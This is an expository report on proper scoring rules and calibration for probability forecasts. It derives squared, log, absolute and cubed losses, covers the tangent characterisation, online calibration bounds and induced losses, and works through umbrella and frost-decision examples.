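# Proper scoring rules and bimonotone loss functions in calibrated prediction

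## What does it mean to score a probability forecast, and what does it mean for one to be calibrated?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not. For example, a forecast might give a 30% chance of rain this afternoon. By evening we know whether it rained, but we never observe the 30%, so judging such forecasts is a problem in its own right. Meteorologists, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have worked on it since at least 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by their squared error.

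People commonly judge probability forecasts in two ways. One is to give the forecaster a penalty that depends on the stated probability and on what happened, and to add up the penalties. The other is to check whether the forecasts are calibrated, so that, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Two families of penalty matter when people act on forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that a forecaster minimises, on average, by stating the true probability. A bimonotone loss is a penalty that never rises as the action moves towards what happened. Both appear in theorems that guarantee good decisions for everyone who relies on the same stream of forecasts.

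### Outcomes, actions and losses

A forecaster states each morning the probability p that it will rain that afternoon. The outcome y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Someone who hears the forecast responds with an action a, a number between 0 and 1. For a person deciding about an umbrella, a = 1 could mean carrying it and a = 0 leaving it at home. The loss ℓ(a, y) is the penalty for taking action a when the outcome is y, so a lower loss is always better.

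In their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) assign losses to the umbrella decision. Carrying the umbrella on a dry day has loss ℓ(1, 0) = 0.1, getting caught in the rain without it has loss ℓ(0, 1) = 0.9, and the other two combinations have zero loss.

In the morning y is still unknown, so the best the umbrella owner can do is compare expected losses. If rain has probability p, the expected loss of action a is

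(1 − p)·ℓ(a, 0) + p·ℓ(a, 1).

Carrying the umbrella has expected loss 0.1·(1 − p), and leaving it has expected loss 0.9·p. The two are equal at p = 0.1, so the owner should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is 10% or more. At 30%, the expected loss is 0.07 for carrying it and 0.27 for leaving it.

The host of a garden party might lose 0.5 by moving indoors on a dry day and 0.5 by staying out in the rain. By the same calculation, the host should move indoors once the chance of rain reaches 50%. A forecaster who only has to state a probability might face the squared loss ℓ(a, y) = (a − y)², known as Brier's score, where the action a is the stated probability. If the true chance is 0.3, stating 0.3 has an expected squared loss of 0.21, stating 0.5 has 0.25, and stating 0 has 0.30.

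In this report, the action is always the first argument of a loss, but the literature has no standard order. Gopalan and Hu put the outcome first, as does *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026), which also uses the letter a for the outcome. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) puts the forecast first, but describes forecast users by the payoffs they maximise instead of the losses they minimise. The order makes no difference for squared loss, but in the umbrella example, swapping the arguments turns a loss of 0.1 into a loss of 0.9.

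### Calibration

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the classic definition of calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for every probability of rain they state, it rains on that proportion of the days for which they stated it.

Real records never match exactly, so one needs a measure of the mismatch. For each value p that the forecaster has used, let n_p be the number of days with that forecast and m_p the number of those days on which it rained. If the forecasts were spot on, p·n_p of those days would have been wet. The total calibration error is the sum of the gaps over all the values used:

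Cal = Σ_p |p·n_p − m_p|.

Here is an invented record of twenty days, with the squared loss alongside for later.

| Stated p | Days n_p | Wet days m_p | p·n_p | Gap | Total squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| All | 20 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 3.25 |

The total calibration error is 2 days, or 0.1 per day. The forecaster overstated the chance of rain on the 20% days and understated it on the 50% days. The forecasts added up to exactly the number of wet days (8), but the two gaps do not cancel because the calibration error adds the absolute gaps for each forecast probability.

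A calibration error of 2 over twenty days is hardly bad. Someone who states 50% before each of twenty tosses of a fair coin gives the correct probability every time, yet has an average error of about 1.8 because the number of heads is rarely exactly ten. Over T tosses this unavoidable error grows like √T, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) gives this floor as the standard starting point for lower bounds on calibration error. Forecasters should therefore be judged by how fast their error grows. A forecaster whose error stays at 0.1 per day for ten thousand days has a real problem.

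### Why calibration is not accuracy

It rained on 8 of the 20 days, a base rate of 0.4. Suppose a rival had forecast 40% every morning. The rival used only one value, and 0.4 × 20 = 8 is the number of wet days, so the rival's calibration error is zero. This base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts give no information about which days to bring an umbrella. Dawid made this point in 1982, and it appears in nearly every introduction to the subject, for example Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*.

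Squared loss does distinguish between the two forecasters. The rival loses 0.36 on each of the 8 wet days and 0.16 on each of the 12 dry days, for a total of 4.80. The forecaster in the table is less calibrated but has a clearly lower total loss, 3.25.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain where the difference comes from by splitting forecasting into two jobs. The forecaster sorts days into bins (all the days with the same forecast), and puts a label on each bin (the forecast itself). Total squared loss is then the sum of two parts:

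- the calibration part, which adds up the squared distance between each day's label and the actual frequency of rain in its bin
- the refinement part, which measures how mixed the bins are, meaning how much wet and dry days still vary inside each one.

The score for the record in the table splits into 0.27 for calibration and 2.98 for refinement, while the base-rate forecast's score splits into 0 and 4.80. The base-rate forecast's single probability matches the observed frequency, but its one bin mixes cases with different outcomes.

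In their own example, rain and dry weather alternate, with rain on odd days. One forecaster states 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another states 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has an average squared loss of 0 and the second 0.25. A third forecaster states 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. This forecaster is miscalibrated, because it always rains on the 75% days, but separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly and has an average squared loss of only 0.0625.

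This third forecaster also beats the constant 50% for people with different losses. Anyone whose choice changes at a probability between 25% and 75% makes the right choice every day, and anyone whose choice changes outside that range makes the same choices under both forecasts. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives a similar rain example, where a miscalibrated forecast is at least as good as the calibrated base rate for every decision problem and often strictly better.

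Calibration is still useful. It concerns whether the stated probabilities can be taken at face value, while accuracy also depends on how much the forecaster knows. Poor calibration is easy to correct afterwards (if it rained on 40% of the days given a 70% forecast, one can change the 70% to 40%), but relabelling cannot separate days with different chances of rain that received the same forecast.

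### Regret and comparators

A total loss of 3.25 means little by itself, because some weather is harder to predict. Forecasters are therefore usually measured against comparators, which are rival rules applied to the same days. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best comparator, so it is positive when that comparator would have done better.

The simplest comparator takes the same action every day. Over T days with base rate β, the total loss of a fixed action is T times its expected loss under probability β, so the best fixed action in hindsight is whichever one suits a forecast of β. That is why the base-rate forecaster makes a natural benchmark. Against it, the forecaster in the table has the following regrets, depending on whose loss one counts:

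| Loss | Acting on the forecasts | Acting on the base rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 3.25 | 4.80 | −1.55 |
| Party host | 2.00 | 4.00 | −2.00 |
| Umbrella owner | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |

(The host moves indoors when the forecast is exactly 50%.) The umbrella owner gains nothing from the forecasts because they never fall below 10%, so the owner carries the umbrella every day with or without them.

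Comparators can be cleverer than a constant. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, let each comparator f see a context x_t on day t, which for rain might be the morning's air pressure. With a_t for the action on day t, the regret against a class F of such rules is

Σ_t ℓ(a_t, y_t) − min over f in F of Σ_t ℓ(f(x_t), y_t).

Regret depends heavily on the choice of F. In the alternating weather above, the forecaster who always states 50% has zero regret against the base rate. If F also includes a comparator that uses whether the date is odd, the same forecaster's regret under squared loss grows by 0.25 every day.

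Theorems in this area typically show that regret grows more slowly than T, for instance in proportion to √T. The shortfall per day then shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the forecasts do at least as well on average as the best comparator.

### Fixed distributions and adversaries

So far we have treated the weather as a list of outcomes. To prove theorems, we need an assumption about how those outcomes are generated, and there are two standard ones.

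In the batch setting, pairs of features and outcomes (x, y) come from one fixed probability distribution. A predictor is a function p(x), learned from a sample, and its loss is an average over the distribution. It is calibrated if, among all x given the forecast v, the event has probability exactly v. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) makes explicit that this is weaker than knowing the true probability for each x. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated predictor may give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30%, because the two average over different groups of days. Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve in this setting, since one can estimate the overall average outcome and predict it for every x.

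The online setting assumes no distribution over outcomes. Each day the forecaster states p_t knowing only the past, then learns y_t. The guarantee must hold for every possible sequence of outcomes, as if an adversary were choosing them to make the forecaster look bad. Such a guarantee doesn't require assuming that next year will resemble this one. Versions differ in how much the adversary may react. Kleinberg and colleagues have the adversary fix all the outcomes before the first day. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, let the adversary use the whole history, but not the forecast for the current day.

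The base-rate trick no longer works, because nobody knows the base rate until the last day is over. No forecaster who follows a predictable rule can guarantee a small calibration error. An adversary who knows the rule can work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 1/2, and the errors at any given p all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel and the calibration error is at least T/2. Oakes (1985) gave an early argument of this type in reply to Dawid.

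Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can make the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies on any sequence by drawing each forecast at random. The adversary may know the odds of each draw but cannot foresee its result. Dai and Fishelson credit Sergiu Hart with a short calculation of the size of the error. Suppose first that the forecaster could see the adversary's probability of rain for the day and rounded it to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Over T days, rounding adds an error of at most about T/N. Random variation adds about √n_p at each value p, where n_p is the number of days on which p is forecast, and this comes to at most about √(N·T) in total. Choosing N near T^(1/3) balances the two errors at about T^(2/3). A minimax argument, which swaps the order of moves in a two-player game, then shows that some randomised strategy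 does as well without seeing the adversary's probability.

The T^(2/3) rate was the best known for more than two decades. Dai and Fishelson have now lowered the exponent to about 0.6629, the first explicit value below 2/3. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) reports that no forecaster can guarantee an exponent below 0.54389. The best achievable exponent therefore lies between these two values, so calibration error against an adversary must grow faster than the √T that chance alone would produce in coin tossing.

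### One forecast, many users

Doing well on one loss, such as squared loss, isn't enough to make a forecaster useful, as Kleinberg and colleagues show with a small example. It rains on the first 50 of 100 days and stays dry on the last 50. The forecaster always states 100% or 0%, and is right on 80% of the days in each half. The total squared loss is 20, lower than the 25 from forecasting the base rate of 50% every day.

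If the umbrella owner follows those forecasts, the total loss is 10. (Kleinberg and colleagues use a gambler at nine-to-one odds, whose choice also flips at 10%.) On 10 wet days the forecast was 0%, so the owner left the umbrella at home and lost 9 in total. On 10 dry days the owner carried it unnecessarily and lost 1 in total. Had the owner ignored the forecasts and acted on the base rate of 50%, they would have carried the umbrella every day and lost 5. Following the forecasts therefore doubled the owner's loss, even though the forecaster is ahead on squared loss.

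Foster and Hart observe in *Proper Calibeating* that every decision made under uncertainty has its own loss. The forecaster usually doesn't know these losses, and some users may arrive only after the forecasts are issued. What conditions must a single sequence of forecasts satisfy so that each user, acting on the forecasts to suit their own loss, does about as well as they would have with the best alternative rule?

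## When does a loss reward an honest probability?

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and will receive a penalty that depends on the stated probability and whether it rains. Under some losses, the forecaster does best by saying 70%, but under others, including one that most people would consider natural, the forecaster does best by saying 100%. Anyone who relies on the forecast should therefore care which kind of loss is used.

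Here the action a is the stated probability, and p is the probability that the forecaster believes. The expected loss from stating a has the same form as the umbrella owner's:

R(a, p) = (1 − p)·ℓ(a, 0) + p·ℓ(a, 1).

The loss ℓ is proper if, for every belief p, stating a = p minimizes R(a, p). It is strictly proper if, for every p, any other statement makes R(a, p) larger. Strictness matters because a penalty that is the same whatever the forecaster says is also proper, as Border notes in *Convexity and incentive design*, but gives the forecaster no reason to tell the truth.

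Multiplying a loss by a positive number does not affect whether it is proper, and neither does adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. Adding 5 to the loss on every wet day raises the expected loss of every stated probability equally, so it does not change which one is best.

Proper losses are usually called proper scoring rules, and their sign convention varies. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards for the forecaster to maximise. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat them as penalties, as most recent work does, and concede that "loss function" would be the better name.

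### Four losses put to the test

For squared loss, ℓ(a, y) = (a − y)², the expected loss is

R(a, p) = (1 − p)·a² + p·(1 − a)².

The derivative of the expected squared loss R(a, p) with respect to a is 2(1 − p)a − 2p(1 − a), which simplifies to 2(a − p). This is negative when a is below p, zero at a = p, and positive above, so the honest statement is the only minimum and squared loss is strictly proper. Multiplying out the expected loss gives R(a, p) = (a − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the extra expected loss from stating a instead of p, and the second does not depend on a.

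Log loss charges the forecaster minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so ℓ(a, 1) = −ln a and ℓ(a, 0) = −ln(1 − a). The expected loss is −p·ln a − (1 − p)·ln(1 − a), and its derivative is

−p/a + (1 − p)/(1 − a) = (a − p) / (a(1 − a)).

The denominator is positive for every a strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign again depends only on a − p, and log loss is also strictly proper. Unlike squared loss, log loss has no upper limit, and a forecaster who says 0% has an infinite loss if it rains. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open evaluates its forecasters by squared loss, while its rival Metaculus uses log loss.

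Absolute error, ℓ(a, y) = |a − y|, looks just as reasonable. If it rains, the forecaster loses 1 − a, and if it stays dry, a. The expected loss is

R(a, p) = (1 − p)·a + p·(1 − a) = p + (1 − 2p)·a,

which is a straight line in a. A straight line has its lowest point at one end. With a belief of 0.7 the line is 0.7 − 0.4a, so the honest statement has an expected loss of 0.42, and saying 100% brings it down to 0.30. Any belief above one half makes 100% the best statement, and any belief below one half makes 0% the best. Absolute error is therefore not proper.

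The mistake is easy to make because an honest statement would minimise the distance |a − p| between the stated and true probabilities. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain why this distance cannot be used as an expected loss. A scorer sees only y, so any usable expected loss must be an average of the penalties for y = 0 and y = 1, weighted by 1 − p and p. For a fixed a, that average is a straight line in p, whereas |a − p| has a bend at p = a.

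The fourth loss, the 0–1 loss, treats a forecast of 50% or more as predicting rain and a lower one as predicting a dry day. The loss is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. (The party host's loss is half of this.) The expected loss is 1 − p for every a of at least 1/2 and p for every smaller a. For a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.3, and forecasts of 51% and 100% achieve it as well as an honest 70%. The 0–1 loss is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

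Here is the expected loss of five statements under each loss, for a forecaster who believes 0.7.

| Stated a | Squared | Log | Absolute | 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.950 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Buja and colleagues checked the family of losses |a − y|^r and found that only r = 2, the squared error, is proper. At the honest statement a = p, the derivative of the expected loss is r·p(1 − p)·(p^(r−2) − (1 − p)^(r−2)), which is zero for every p only if r = 2. With smaller powers the best statement is more extreme than the forecaster's belief, and with larger powers it is closer to 1/2. If the belief is 0.7, the best statement is about 0.84 for r = 1.5 and about 0.60 for r = 3.

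Some scores used in practice are improper. Giving forecasters credit equal to the probability they assigned to what happened encourages the same exaggeration as absolute error, because for a yes-or-no event that credit is 1 minus the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery describe a subtler case, the skill score, which meteorologists use to compare a forecaster with a standard reference such as the long-run frequency of rain. For squared loss it equals 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's loss to the reference's. The numerator is proper but the ratio isn't, because the outcome also affects the denominator. Suppose the score covers a single day, the reference forecast is a 20% chance of rain, and the forecaster believes the chance is 50%. If it stays dry, the reference's loss is only 0.04, so the ratio multiplies the forecaster's loss by 25. If it rains, the reference's loss is 0.64, and the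 multiplier is about 1.6. The forecaster gets the best expected skill score by stating 1/17, or about 6%. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from this kind of hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the defect matters most for short records.

### The curve behind every proper loss

One could go on testing losses one at a time, but there is a description of all the proper ones at once. It uses the least expected loss that a forecaster with belief p can achieve,

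L(p) = the minimum of R(a, p) over all statements a.

If the loss is proper, reporting the true probability p minimizes the expected loss, so L(p) = R(p, p). For squared loss, L(p) = p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p = 1/2.

L is always concave, meaning that its graph never falls below the straight line joining any two of its points. To see why, suppose the chance of rain is 20% or 60%, depending on whether a front arrives overnight, and the two cases are equally likely. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the front will arrive has a belief of 40% and an expected loss of L(0.4). One who does know has an expected loss equal to the average of L(0.2) and L(0.6). That average can't exceed L(0.4), because the second forecaster could always ignore the extra information and forecast 40%. For squared loss, the average is 0.20 and L(0.4) is 0.24.

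Now fix a statement a and let the belief p vary. The expected loss R(a, p) is then a straight line in p, running from the height ℓ(a, 0) at p = 0 to the height ℓ(a, 1) at p = 1. Every statement has its own line, and L is the lowest of all of them at each p. If the loss is proper, the line for the statement a touches L at p = a, because that is where a is the honest thing to say, and it never goes below L anywhere else. A straight line that touches a smooth curve and stays on one side of it is a tangent, so this one has slope L′(a). Following it from the point of contact back to p = 0, and forward to p = 1, gives the two losses:

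ℓ(a, 0) = L(a) − a·L′(a)

ℓ(a, 1) = L(a) + (1 − a)·L′(a).

So the curve L determines the whole loss. Conversely, any smooth concave curve on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a proper loss if we define ℓ(a, 0) and ℓ(a, 1) by these two formulas. The expected loss of stating a with belief p is then the height at p of the tangent drawn at a. Tangents to a concave curve lie on or above it, and the tangent drawn at p touches it at p, so stating a = p minimizes the expected loss. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it only once and the loss is strictly proper.

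Take L(p) = p(1 − p), whose slope is 1 − 2p. The formulas give

ℓ(a, 0) = a(1 − a) − a(1 − 2a) = a²

ℓ(a, 1) = a(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − 2a) = (1 − a)²,

which is squared loss again. At a = 0.7, for instance, the curve has height 0.21 and slope −0.4, and the tangent runs from 0.49 at p = 0 to 0.09 at p = 1. Those are the squared losses of a 70% forecast on a dry day and on a wet one.

The same recipe gives log loss when applied to the Shannon entropy, −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p). A less familiar curve, 2√(p(1 − p)), gives ℓ(a, 0) = √(a/(1 − a)) and ℓ(a, 1) = √((1 − a)/a). Buja and colleagues found that boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many weak predictors, implicitly uses this loss. Boosting minimises an exponential penalty on a score that is not a probability, and converting the score into a probability turns the penalty into this proper loss.

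The curve can also have corners. For the 0–1 loss, L(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p, a tent with its peak at p = 1/2. The tangent at 0.7 follows the whole right side of the tent, so it touches L at every belief from 1/2 to 1. This is why forecasts of 51% and 100% get the same loss. The peak has no single tangent, and any line through it that stays on or above the tent can be used instead. Treating exactly 50% as a prediction of rain amounts to choosing one of these lines.

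Absolute error has the same tent for its L, but it is not proper, so the curve alone does not make a loss proper. The line for the statement 0.7 runs from 0.7 at p = 0 down to 0.3 at p = 1. It meets the tent only at the peak and is well above it at p = 0.7, where a proper loss's line would touch it.

### What a misreport costs

The same picture gives the price of dishonesty. A forecaster who believes p and states a has an expected loss equal to the height of the tangent at a, when the lowest available was the height of the curve. The gap between them is

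D(a, p) = L(a) + L′(a)·(p − a) − L(p).

Suppose the belief is 0.7 and the statement 0.9. Under squared loss the tangent at 0.9 has height 0.25 above p = 0.7 and the curve has height 0.21, so the misreport costs 0.04. That is (0.9 − 0.7)², and in general D(a, p) = (a − p)² for squared loss. Under log loss the cost is

D(a, p) = p·ln(p/a) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which statisticians use to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it comes to 0.154. Someone who believes 0.9 and states 0.7 loses only 0.116, so the cost isn't symmetric, as it is for squared loss.

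For small errors, the extra expected loss is roughly −½·L″(p)·(a − p)², where L″ is the second derivative, so it grows faster where the curve bends more sharply. The squared-loss curve, p(1 − p), bends equally everywhere, so an error of 0.9 percentage points adds 0.000081 whether the true probability is 1% or 50%. The entropy curve for log loss bends more sharply near 0 and 1, so reporting 50.9% when the truth is 50% adds about 0.00016, while reporting 0.1% when the truth is 1% adds about 0.014, nearly ninety times as much. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand matters, as it does for an insurer of dams.

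Buja and colleagues also prove that, for any proper loss, R(a, p) never falls as the stated probability moves further from the forecaster's belief in either direction. A forecaster who intends to report a higher probability than they believe therefore has no reason to raise it more than necessary.

### How the theory developed

Border traces probability forecasting to W. E. Cooke, who began attaching rough probabilities to his forecasts in Western Australia in 1905. E. B. Garriott, an American forecaster, objected that the public wanted its forecasts "expressed concisely and in unequivocal terms".

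In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier complained that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. He proposed a score that, he argued, could not influence a forecaster in any undesirable way. It adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it is twice the squared loss used here and runs from 0 to 2. On ten actual rain forecasts, the score was 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

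Brier also showed that no constant forecast beats the base rate, and said that forecasters would soon learn that false certainty does not improve their scores. This is close to propriety, but Border finds the argument hard to follow and credits I. J. Good with the first clear proof of strict propriety, which he gave for log loss shortly afterwards.

John McCarthy stated the general requirement in 1956 and announced that proper scores correspond to convex functions. The functions are convex because he counted rewards rather than losses. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the problem he had had in mind. Someone who pays a weatherman for advice wants him to reveal his real probabilities and to carry out the experiments that the payer would have carried out in his place. McCarthy's answer was to sell the weatherman the business and add a fair side bet on the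 weather. He also wrote that a reader named Gleason had found an error in the case of two kinds of weather, but that he, McCarthy, never understood exactly what was at issue.

The 1956 paper contained no proof, but Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) supplied one in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, using convex analysis. In the same year, Leonard Savage's article on eliciting personal probabilities made proper scores a foundation for the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Savage called his version of the representation "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery (2007) made it rigorous and extended it from lists of categories to forecasts of almost anything, such as tomorrow's temperature or the path of a storm. Waghmare and Ziegel describe continuing work on new scores for these richer outcomes and on using scores to train generative models. For a yes-or-no event, the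 tangent construction gives every proper score.

### What a proper loss does not guarantee

A proper loss is guaranteed to reward honest forecasts only if the forecaster cares solely about expected loss. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% gives a squared loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 50% gives a loss of 0.25 either way. A risk-averse forecaster could reasonably prefer the certain loss and report 50% despite believing 70%.

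Training a model by minimising a proper loss recovers the true probabilities if the model can vary over a sufficiently rich class of functions, as Buja and colleagues note. With a more restricted class, the model with the smallest loss can be miscalibrated. In an invented example, a barometer gives readings of 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the true chances of rain at these readings are 20%, 20% and 80%. A modeller with unlimited data fits a straight line to the readings by minimising squared loss, which is strictly proper. The best line gives forecasts of 10%, 40% and 70%. The model is miscalibrated, because it rains on 20% of the days with a 10% forecast and also on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast.

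The base-rate forecast of 40% every day is also a straight line, and it is calibrated, but the fitting did not choose it because its expected loss is higher. Waghmare and Ziegel show that for any proper loss, the expected loss equals uncertainty minus discrimination plus miscalibration. Uncertainty is L at the base rate, here 0.24. Discrimination is the average extra loss, measured by D, from stating the base rate instead of the actual frequency of rain for each forecast, here 0.08. Miscalibration is the average extra loss from stating the forecasts themselves instead of those frequencies, here 0.02. (For squared loss, uncertainty minus discrimination is the refinement part in Foster and Hart's split.) The tilted line has an expected loss of 0.24 − 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.18, against 0.24 for the flat one, because its gain from telling wet days from dry ones is larger than its miscalibration.

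Relabelling the forecasts with the actual frequencies would have removed the miscalibration and cut the loss to 0.16. So if a class of models contains every relabelling of its own members, the model with the smallest expected loss under a strictly proper loss function must be calibrated. This guarantee applies only to the expected loss, and a training sample gives only an estimate of that. A model flexible enough to memorise its sample can assign a 100% chance of rain to every wet day in it and 0% to every dry one. This gives a training loss of zero, but the model can still be badly overconfident about days it hasn't seen.

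Proper losses all rank a forecaster who states the true probabilities first, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose the true chance of rain is 1% on half of the days and 50% on the other half. Ada is right on the 50% days but says 0.1% on the 1% days. Ben is right on the 1% days but says 55% on the 50% days. The table shows how much each one's average loss exceeds that of a forecaster who always states the true probability.

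| | Squared loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.00004 | 0.0070 |
| Ben | 0.00125 | 0.0025 |

Ada is far ahead on squared loss and clearly behind on log loss. These are expected values, so a longer record would only make the disagreement more certain. Waghmare and Ziegel, citing Andrew Patton's 2020 work, say that such disagreement is unavoidable and that the loss has to be chosen to suit the application. Buja and colleagues suggest putting most of the bend in L near the probability at which the decision changes, which is 10% for the umbrella owner. Squared loss gives no special weight to probabilities near 10%, so forecasts with a good total squared loss could still double the owner's losses. Choosing the loss this way works if the forecaster knows who will use the forecasts and what their losses are.

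## How does a probability become an action?

A forecaster who publishes one probability for thousands of people cannot pick a loss to suit each of them, so each user takes the action that, given that probability, has the lowest expected loss under their own penalties. The umbrella owner, for example, carries the umbrella whenever the forecast is 10% or more. The same calculation works for almost any loss, and every user who makes it is in effect scoring the forecaster with a proper loss.

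### The best action for a stated probability

For a loss ℓ, the post-processing map k sends each probability p to an action with the lowest expected loss when y = 1 has probability p:

k(p) = an action a that minimises (1 − p)·ℓ(a, 0) + p·ℓ(a, 1).

In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022) call k the optimal post-processing for ℓ. Each loss has its own map k, and a user who knows their loss can work out the whole map before seeing any forecasts.

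Squared error is strictly proper, so the best action is k(p) = p. Under absolute error, k(p) is 0 when p is below 1/2 and 1 when p is above it. When p is exactly 1/2, every action is equally good.

Cubed error, ℓ(a, y) = |a − y|³, has a less obvious map. The expected loss is (1 − p)·a³ + p·(1 − a)³, and its derivative is 3(1 − p)·a² − 3p·(1 − a)². Setting this to zero and taking square roots gives a/(1 − a) = √p/√(1 − p), so

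k(p) = √p / (√p + √(1 − p)).

If p = 0.2, then √p is half of √(1 − p), and the best action is 1/3. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 1/27 + 0.2 × 8/27, or about 0.089. The action 0.2 has an expected loss of about 0.109. Cubing the error penalizes large misses heavily, so the user does better by choosing an action closer to 1/2.

*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) gives the best action for any power r above 1 as k(p) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(r − 1))). The table shows how this action changes with r.

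| Probability p | Absolute error (r = 1) | r = 1.5 | Squared error (r = 2) | Cubed error (r = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | any | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Only squared error leaves the probability unchanged. A loss can also be defined as proper if, for every probability p, p itself is among the best actions (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025, *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*).

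### A farmer and a frost forecast

A farmer has to decide in the evening whether to cover a crop. Let y = 1 mean frost and a = 1 mean covering the crop. Covering has a loss of 0.3 whatever the weather. Leaving the crop uncovered has a loss of 1 if there is a frost and 0 if the night is mild. If the probability of frost is p, the expected loss is 0.3 with covering and p without, so the farmer should cover the crop when p is at least 0.3.

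Covering only part of the field doesn't help. If a is the share covered, the loss is 0.3a on a mild night and 0.3a + (1 − a) on a frosty one, so the expected loss is p + (0.3 − p)·a. This is a straight line in a, as with absolute error, so it has a minimum at a = 0 or a = 1.

Once the farmer chooses this map, the forecast determines the action, so the farmer's loss depends only on the forecast and the weather. This loss, ℓ(k(p), y), is the induced loss.

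| Forecast p | Action k(p) | Loss on a mild night | Loss on a frosty night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0 (leave uncovered) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 or more | 1 (cover) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Raising the forecast from 29% to 30% changes the farmer's loss, but raising it from 30% to 99% does not. Subtracting 0.3 from both frosty-night entries doesn't affect which forecast is best, and it leaves a loss of 0.7 for a missed frost, 0.3 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. This is the threshold rule at 0.3, one of the simplest proper losses.

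### Why every induced loss is proper

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p but states q. The user hears q and takes the action k(q). Judged by the forecaster's belief, the expected loss is R(k(q), p), where R(a, p) is again the expected loss of action a under probability p. If the forecaster had stated p, the user would have taken k(p). By definition, no action has a lower expected loss under p than k(p), and k(q) is just another action. So

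R(k(p), p) ≤ R(k(q), p)

for every q, which means that the honest forecast minimises the expected induced loss.

The proof requires only a best action for each probability, whatever the shape of ℓ. In *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, Dawid and Musio (2014) give the argument in one line and conclude that virtually any decision problem produces a proper scoring rule.

A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2 would state 1/3 if scored directly on cubed error. If a user applies the map k to the forecast, k makes that adjustment, so the forecaster can state 0.2. Stating 1/3 would lead the user to the action 0.41, with an expected loss of 0.097 instead of 0.089.

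Even a perverse loss induces a proper one. For example, ℓ(a, y) = 1 − |a − y| penalises an action more the closer it is to the outcome. The best action is 1 when p is below 1/2 and 0 when p is above it. A user who takes this action loses 0 if the forecast was on the correct side of 1/2 and 1 if it was on the wrong side, which is the 0–1 loss. Absolute error also induces the 0–1 loss, so two users who penalise actions in opposite ways can incur the same loss from the same forecast.

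Brehmer and Gneiting use this construction to make improper scores proper. They point out that the average 0–1 loss is the misclassification rate, which they call the most popular performance measure in yes-or-no classification, and that bloggers were wrong to call it improper.

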